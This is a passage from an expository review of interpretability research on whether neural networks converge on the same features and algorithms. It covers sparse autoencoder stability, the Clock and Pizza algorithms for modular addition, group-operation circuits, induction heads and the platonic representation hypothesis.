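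A sparse autoencoder relies on the same assumption that few features are present at once. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activity of another network. Given an activity vector h, it computes a list z of feature activities, usually much longer than h, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the W's and b's to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Some autoencoders keep few features active by penalising the total size of z (below, "penalty autoencoders"), while TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest entries. Researchers treat each column of W_dec, which is a direction in the original activity space, as one feature. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported using this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into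 more than 4,000 features.

### Comparing features across networks

A direction in one network's activity space, like an individual unit, has no ready-made counterpart in another network. One way to find matches is to train an autoencoder on each network and check which features are active on the same inputs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that identified corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different architectures. The number of matches depends on how strict the matching is.

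Another solution is to train one autoencoder on several networks at once. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thasarathan and colleagues did this for a small set of image networks and recovered a shared set of directions. An autoencoder trained on two networks at once is often called a crosscoder. Each of its features has one activity value and a separate direction in each network, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards. If a feature's direction in one network has almost no length, only the other network uses it.

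Training tends to bias a crosscoder towards shared features. The crosscoder can have only a few features active at a time, and one feature that serves both networks uses less of that allowance than two separate ones. Features that are only roughly alike may therefore be merged, so a large number of shared features in a crosscoder is weaker evidence of convergence than the same number of matches between separately trained autoencoders.

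With separate autoencoders, however, a missing match could mean either that the second network lacks the feature or that its autoencoder failed to find it. To tell which, researchers can train two autoencoders on the same network.

### Different features from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with several language models. The autoencoders in each comparison saw the same data, and only their seeds differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the activity from it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

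For Pythia-160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder was active on stray characters inside words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but should not be read as a complete list of the features the network uses.

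The two autoencoders learned different features even though they were trained on the same network, which is a serious problem for using autoencoders to compare networks. If autoencoders trained on two different networks shared 30% of their features, the networks themselves might still agree almost completely.

Penalty autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that small penalty autoencoders shared over 90% of their features. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, agreement fell as the autoencoders became larger and rose with longer training.

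*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to produce approximately the same features and activities, apart from their order and sign. One obstacle to identifiability is that most autoencoders allow only positive activities, so a property that varies in two directions needs two features pointing opposite ways. The standard theory has trouble with such features because they lie along almost the same line.

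### Whether the network or the autoencoder varies

To study the features that fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features did so in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The 75% is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the networks and autoencoder sizes differed, and Paulo and Belrose required both sets of weights to match.

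The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also more often concerned the surface form of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

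The unstable features were also concentrated in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the stable ones covered, and the subspace from one run fitted the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible reason on artificial data with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the eighty almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many other sets of directions can replace the twenty in the plane and rebuild the data about equally well, and the seed affects which set training finds. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in neurons, where networks shared subspaces but had different individual units.

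Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature. In their main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after training on ten billion tokens. Switching to penalty autoencoders had a larger effect, leaving under 1% of features unstable, but their reconstructions were worse at similar levels of sparsity.

When autoencoders were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of their features failed to recur across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of those features could still score well. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reveal nothing about what a network has learned, and recurrence across seeds is the better test.

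Experiments on small networks trained to solve the equations of physics more clearly separate the properties of a network from those of the autoencoder used to study it. In *PhysSAE* (2026), matched features from three autoencoders trained on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the features' causal effects were gave stable results across networks trained from different seeds. So a conclusion about a network can be reproducible even when the features used to reach it are not.

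Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six statistics that are easy to compute from a single TopK run predict which features will be stable. The best predictor is crowding. Features whose directions have many close neighbours are more likely to recur than isolated ones. Part of this effect could come from the matching procedure, since a crowded region contains more candidates for a match.

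The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed, though broader groups of related features may be more consistent. It recommends that researchers report stability whenever they evaluate an autoencoder. Given these studies, low overlap between autoencoders is weak evidence that networks differ. The studies do not establish how much networks agree, because that requires comparing the overlap between networks with the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same network.

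### What 162 image networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues avoided matching neurons or autoencoder features by starting from similarity matrices. They gave 162 image networks the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they took the activity vectors in the second-to-last layer and computed the similarity of every pair of photographs, so that identical vectors score 1 and distant ones score near 0. They then approximated the matrix S by a product

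S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

where W has one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, for example, and another to red things. The weights belong to photographs, so dimensions from different networks can be compared directly.

Mahner and colleagues scored each dimension's universality by matching one network's 50 dimensions one to one with another's and measuring how similar the matched weights were. They averaged the result over the other 161 networks and corrected for the score expected from shuffled photographs. A score near 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a score near 1 means that every network has the dimension.

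The 8,100 dimensions scored between about 0 and 0.54. Repeating the procedure on the same network gave a median score of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only about 64% of the achievable score. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

People then looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. They could identify no meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a shared appearance. When dimensions specific to a few networks did have a clear meaning, it was more often visual, such as a colour or texture.

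Mahner and colleagues next looked for what makes one network's dimensions more universal than another's:

| Factor | Networks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | No correlation (−0.04) |
| Number of parameters | 162 | No reliable correlation (0.08) |
| Architecture | 64 trained on the same labelled images | No significant difference |
| Size of the labelled training set | 6 with a smaller set, 6 with a larger one | No significant difference |
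| Source of captioned images | 7 of one design | Scores varied less than among 7 random networks |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 of one design | One group of methods scored higher, but not significantly |
| Learning from captions, images or both | 9 trained on the same data | No significant difference |
| Visual task | 23 of one design, trained on the same images | Recognising objects and scenes gave the highest scores |

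The study concludes that no single factor accounts for universality. The evidence for this is good for accuracy and size, where the samples were large, but weaker for the training objective, because comparisons of nine or ten networks can easily miss a real difference. The visual task clearly did matter among the 23 networks of one design, though all of them scored low compared with the full set. Training data can also matter when it is narrow enough. In a separate comparison of four networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

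Removing a universal dimension also worsened the approximation of a network's similarity matrix by about as much as removing a dimension that few other networks had. Much of what determines which photographs a network represents as similar is therefore specific to that network, and most of that part has no meaning that people could recognise.

The universal dimensions did have more in common with biological vision. Networks with more of them were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74), and at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of the human choices and the other half 37%, a small but consistent gap. Guessing would give 33%.

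The photographs may have influenced these results, because they show everyday objects sorted into categories that people have names for. Mahner and colleagues repeated the scoring with photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and unusual positions, and the networks' ranking stayed much the same (correlation of 0.81). But those photographs still showed everyday objects, and most of the 162 networks were built for tasks that people find useful.

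## Whether networks learn the same algorithms

Two networks can share features and still use them differently. Matching neurons or autoencoder features therefore doesn't show whether the networks share an algorithm, the series of steps by which later layers turn features into an answer. To learn that, researchers have to work out from the weights what each network computes. They have had the most success with small networks trained on mathematical problems.

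### Addition on a circle

The best-studied of these problems is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with a modulus of 12, so 7 + 8 = 3.

One way to solve the problem is to place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and add their angles. The number 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, and the number at 90 degrees is 3.

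The method also works with steps of 150 degrees instead of 30. The number 7 is then at 1,050 degrees, the same position as 330, and 8 is at 1,200, the same as 120. These also add up to 450 degrees, or 90 after removing the full turn, and 3 is again the number at 90 degrees. If one network used the 30-degree circle and another used the 150-degree circle, they would share a method but differ in its components.

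The agreement scores used to compare whole layers would not detect this at all. The two nearest neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8 on the first circle, and 0 and 2 on the second. No number has a nearest neighbour in common on the two circles, so mKNN with k = 2 is 0. Linear CKA between the circles is also exactly 0.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a trained network used this kind of method. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

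For a frequency k, the circle has steps of k × 360/113 degrees, or w = 2πk/113 in radians. The network computes the following:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. It combines them into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

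The network did this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right one.

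The evidence for this account is unusually good because it includes interventions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's output scores with a sum of five cosine terms, one for each frequency, and its error on unseen pairs fell. They report broadly similar results for networks with other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, so the algorithm isn't limited to transformers.

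### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, adds up the vectors at those positions with weights that usually depend on the input. Because it multiplies the vectors by these weights, it can supply the products in step 2 of the Clock.

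With its attention weights fixed, a network still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two positions instead of adding the angles. In addition modulo 12, the average of the positions of 7 and 8 lies at an angle of 225 degrees, and the average for 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3, and both averages lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza, which gives the algorithm its name.

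The network gets from the line to the answer by approximately doubling the angle. Doubling either 45 or 225 degrees gives 90, the position of 3. This needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A layer that turns negative sums into zero can easily compute an absolute value.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Modulo 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre. So is the average of 2 and 8, although the two answers are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

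Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This Pizza network had 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three. It reached 100% with three more circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the original circles were close together. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

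To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of learned and fixed attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the table of learned attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. Networks mostly learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention. Networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

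Two networks can therefore learn the same task from the same data and represent the inputs on the same kind of circle, but compute the answer differently. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular representations of the numbers, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the rest may have been close to circular, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

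McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you split a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, you can find a sum modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 7 + 8, these remainders are 0 and 3, so the answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

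Circles can also sort numbers into groups. With modulus 12 and steps of 120 degrees, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 all fall on the same point, so a number's position on the circle shows only its remainder after division by 3. When the modulus is a prime such as 59, every number gets its own point. McCracken and colleagues propose that neurons in this case respond to numbers that are close together on the circle, which serve as an approximate version of a group like {0, 3, 6, 9}. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and only the right answer is in all of them.

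The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus n and m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 113, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two more. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, including Clocks and Pizzas, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But networks with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the input numbers use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59).

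This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but whether they share an algorithm depends on how detailed a definition of "algorithm" we use. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. However, a single-circle Pizza fails on inputs that a single-circle Clock handles well, a difference this comparison plays down. Predicting a network's mistakes would require knowing which of the two it uses.

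### Reordering five objects

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of problems. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. Turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of reordering five objects, called S₅. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the result of combining two operations from a group.

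Mathematicians often replace the operations in a group with matrices, so that combining two operations becomes multiplying their matrices. The standard term for such a set of matrices is a "representation", but "matrix version" avoids confusion with activity vectors. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal:

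score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Groups have several basic matrix versions, and a network can use any selection of them. S₅ has six, not counting the trivial one, in which every matrix is the number 1. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm the researchers had proposed. But the choice of matrix versions varied with the seed. Across 50 seeds on S₅, most networks used two versions, usually the one-dimensional "sign" version and a four-dimensional "standard" one. Others used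 different versions or more of them, and none used the six-dimensional one.

Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks learn solutions from a shared family, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same one. They had expected networks to prefer simpler versions, but a version's size did not predict well whether networks would learn it. For example, S₅ has two four-dimensional versions, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other.

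In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for S₅ and for S₆, the reorderings of six objects, but found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. Instead, the neurons tracked which cosets the answer could belong to. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a smaller group inside the larger one with one fixed member of the larger group. For example, all the reorderings that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset.

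The simplest case is parity. Every reordering is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and combining two reorderings works like adding even and odd numbers. One neuron receives +1 if the first reordering is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. When the two have the same parity, the inputs cancel and the neuron is inactive. When they differ, the inputs add up to +2 or −2. The neuron outputs zero for −2, so it detects only half of the odd results, and other neurons have to detect the rest.

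Neurons for the other cosets work similarly. When one is active, the answer is not in its coset, for example because object 1 has not moved to position 5. Combining enough of these exclusions leaves only one possible answer.

The activity of more than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks varied less within the cosets of some smaller group than overall, and most of those neurons were almost constant within each coset. Stander and colleagues also replaced the networks' activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, with the absolute value. In the parity example, this makes the neuron's activity 2 for every odd result and 0 for every even one. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the networks' average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not, and that most of Chughtai and colleagues'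 evidence fits both accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier studies had missed. Each matrix in the standard matrix version of S₅ shuffles the same five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The neurons are built from sets of vectors like these, which explains why each neuron seems to use a single matrix version, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and why its activity is constant on cosets.

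It also explains the preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The standard version needs at least five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other four-dimensional version needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested each account by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on S₅ from different seeds. The program based on their own account proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but proved nothing for roughly half. The program based on the coset account proved nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of the account may have been too pessimistic.

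Many of the networks that the paper's own account could not cover departed from it in identifiable ways. One type had larger weights and higher error, as if training had stopped at a worse solution. All 100 networks fit both of the earlier, looser descriptions. So even for networks with the same design and task, the claim that they share a fully specified algorithm is well supported for only about half.

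### Circuits in language models

Language models are too large for this kind of complete analysis, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their findings apply to them. Researchers instead look for the same small circuit in many models. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Attention heads are units in a layer that each carry out attention separately. If a text has mentioned "Marta Quill" and "Marta" appears again, an induction head raises the probability the model gives to "Quill" as the next word.

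It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each word with the word before it. When "Marta" appears again, the induction head looks for a word marked "preceded by Marta", finds "Quill", and copies it. The basic circuit needs at least two layers because the second step uses the result of the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 language models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, at about the time the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The evidence that the heads caused this improvement was strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for larger ones. The finding is still good evidence of universality, since the same two-step circuit appeared in models of very different sizes. But the circuit is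 simple and useful for almost any text that repeats itself, so different models are especially likely to learn it.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the circuits for several simple language tasks through the training of models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The ability to do these tasks, and the types of attention head responsible, emerged after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. All the models came from the Pythia family and were trained on the same text in the same order, so we can't tell from this study whether models trained on different data would match as closely.

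### Several explanations for one network

Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues disagreed about networks with the same design and the same task. This kind of disagreement may be hard to avoid. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found that more than one fitted, in four ways:

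- several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour;
- a single circuit could have several interpretations;
- several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects;
- one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

If two units carry the same signal, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second will both reproduce the output. Similarly, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are the same function, so we cannot tell from the outputs alone which formula a network uses.

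More than one explanation can fit the same network, which weakens claims that two networks learned different algorithms as well as claims that they learned the same one. Researchers who find different circuits in two networks may have picked different explanations that both fit each network, much as two autoencoders trained on one network can find different features. Researchers who look for a known circuit and find it in both may have overlooked another that fits equally well. Interventions help, but they can appear to support a wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got results in the same direction.

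The problem may be less severe for richer tasks. Simple logical functions have few possible inputs, so their behaviour rules out few explanations. Far fewer explanations could account for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings in S₅ as well as the effects of removing particular neurons.

Extra assumptions can also narrow the choice. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a result of this kind for transducers, which are abstract machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce outputs with certain probabilities. One example produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while it receives the action "continue", and pauses when it receives "stay". It needs only two states, but a machine with four states can behave identically, and merging those four states in pairs produces the two-state machine.

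Cifuentes shows that unrestricted transducers can behave almost alike without having almost the same structure, because some simple behaviours have implementations that no approximate merging of states can turn into one another. Linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose every step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, do have almost the same structure when they behave almost alike, provided they use as few dimensions as possible. If such a machine's behaviour is within a small distance ε of a target behaviour that a finite linear transducer can produce, it maps onto the smallest linear machine for that target with an error of at most Γε, where Γ depends only on the target. Under some further conditions, a similar result holds for machines in which the current state, action and output determine the next state.

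The theorem supports convergence in algorithms only if trained networks contain machines of these kinds. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly observed the second kind inside networks, but knows of none that found linear transducers. The linear result also does not cover machines with spare dimensions, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will find the smallest machine.

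## The claim that vision and language models grow alike

Huh and colleagues propose the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is about networks trained on photographs and ordinary text, which are too large for researchers to describe their algorithms completely.

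Huh and colleagues use "platonic representation" to mean a representation of how likely different events in the world are and which of them tend to happen together. A photograph of a storm and a news report about it record the same event, so a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from text could in principle arrive at the same representation. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows and suggest that networks recover more and more of the world that casts them.

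The hypothesis claims that networks' representations agree, that this agreement grows, and that the networks are approaching a model of the world that produced the data. Comparing networks with one another can support the first two claims but not the third. Landau and Keren suggest a more modest reading of the third claim, in which the networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Two networks could reach such a model and still share the distortions in the photographs and texts people publish.

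### Seventy-eight vision models

The first experiment tested for growth within one modality. Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models:

- 17 vision transformers, from very small to very large, trained in several ways, such as on labelled images, by filling in hidden patches or by matching images to captions;
- 60 networks of an older design called ResNet, which learned without labels;
- one ResNet with random weights.

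Huh and colleagues measured ability with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a linear probe on each model's representations. A model counted as solving a task if its score was at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by performance across the tasks and computed the average agreement within each group, using mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365, which was not part of the benchmark.

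Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues described this by adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way."

The models differed in more than size, however. Of the 60 trained ResNets, 56 learned from specialised image collections, many of them synthetic. The weak groups therefore probably contain many networks trained on few ordinary photographs, and the strong groups probably contain many vision transformers, which share a design. The experiment is good evidence that capable vision models agree more than poor ones, but weaker evidence that enlarging a network brings it closer to the others.

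### Comparing an image network with a text network

A vision model can't read a caption, and a language model trained only on text can't take in a photograph, so researchers can't give both the same input. Huh and colleagues got around this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model f_img receives the images x₁, x₂ and so on, the language model f_text receives the captions y₁, y₂ and so on, and each produces its own similarity matrix:

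K_img(i, j) = f_img(xᵢ) · f_img(xⱼ)
K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

Images are compared only with images, and captions only with captions. Row 5 of both matrices describes the same thing, so the usual measures apply. Suppose pair 1 shows a lighthouse, pair 2 a harbour and pair 3 a beetle. If the vision model places the lighthouse photograph closer to the harbour than to the beetle, and the language model does the same with the captions, they agree about those three pairs. For the mKNN score, Huh and colleagues found the ten images nearest to each image and the ten captions nearest to its caption, then compared the two sets.

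From each layer of a vision model, they took the vector that summarises the whole image. From each layer of a language model, they took the average of the vectors for all the caption's tokens, because the last token's vector alone gave no strong signal. They then scored every pair of vision and language layers and kept the highest score.

The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Huh and colleagues measured their ability by how well they predicted 4 million tokens of web text, using the score

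1 − bits per byte

where bits per byte is the average amount of storage the text would need if the model's predictions were used to compress it. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a higher score means a better language model.

The language models' agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images together with their captions, agreed most, but its result can't test whether models trained separately on images and text come to agree. CLIP's agreement fell after further training to classify images.

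The trend depends on how similarity is measured. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. When they adjusted CKA to count only near neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods got smaller. They therefore report growing overlap in which inputs the models place closest to each other.

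### Agreement and performance on other tasks

If agreement reflects a better model of the world, language models with higher agreement should also do better on other tasks. Huh and colleagues compared each language model's agreement with DINOv2, a Meta vision model trained without text, to its scores on two tests. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, rose steadily with agreement. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose sharply only once agreement was fairly high.

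Larger language models tend to be better at most things, so agreement and test scores could rise together without either affecting the other. The link also varies with the test and the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using long, careful descriptions of photographs. Agreement correlated with scores on MMLU (0.66), a set of exam questions from many subjects, and the ARC Challenge (0.73), a set of science questions, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends less on the kind of knowledge a vision model could share.

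With the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.46. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) similarly reports that the original trend weakens and levels off with recent language models.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used a language model to shorten very detailed image descriptions to several lengths, and found that language models agreed more with vision models when the descriptions were longer. Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement fell with shorter captions, but it still correlated with MMLU scores (0.59) when the captions were a tenth of their original length. Clean captions may therefore matter more than long ones for detecting growth in agreement.

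### How to read a score of 0.16

The highest agreement between a vision model and a language model in the 2024 experiment was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means that, on average, an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. If the captions were shuffled, any one pair of layers would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

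Later scores on the same Wikipedia images give some idea of the scale. The three comparisons with DINOv2 below come from Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*:

| Networks compared | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters | 0.154 | Balestriero and LeCun |
| DINOv2 and CLIP's text network | 0.124 | Balestriero and LeCun |
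| DINOv2 and a text network with 109 million parameters | 0.184 | Balestriero and LeCun |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, a language model | 0.143 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision models | 0.538 | Herbst and colleagues |

Balestriero and LeCun trained the small text network to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene. Its representations matched DINOv2's more closely than those of a language model about 660 times its size did, so the training objective can matter more than size.

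The captions explain only part of the gap. With better captions, Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 between vision and text models trained separately. This was higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match. But two models of the same modality scored about 0.5, so a large difference between vision and text models remains.

### The limits Huh and colleagues named

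Some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their mathematical argument for convergence, they assume that every observation preserves all the information about the event, which real photographs and captions don't. They suggest a weaker version of the claim, in which networks can agree only as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of each network allow. The experiment with longer captions fits this version.

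They list other reasons for caution too:

- Robotics has no standard way of representing the world, partly because the hardware is slow and expensive, and they had not seen the same convergence there.
- Developers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and available computer chips favour certain designs. Networks could become more alike for these reasons even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.
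- A system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting the structure of proteins, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

The second is a particular problem for the claim about the endpoint, because agreement caused by developers' choices is not evidence about the world.

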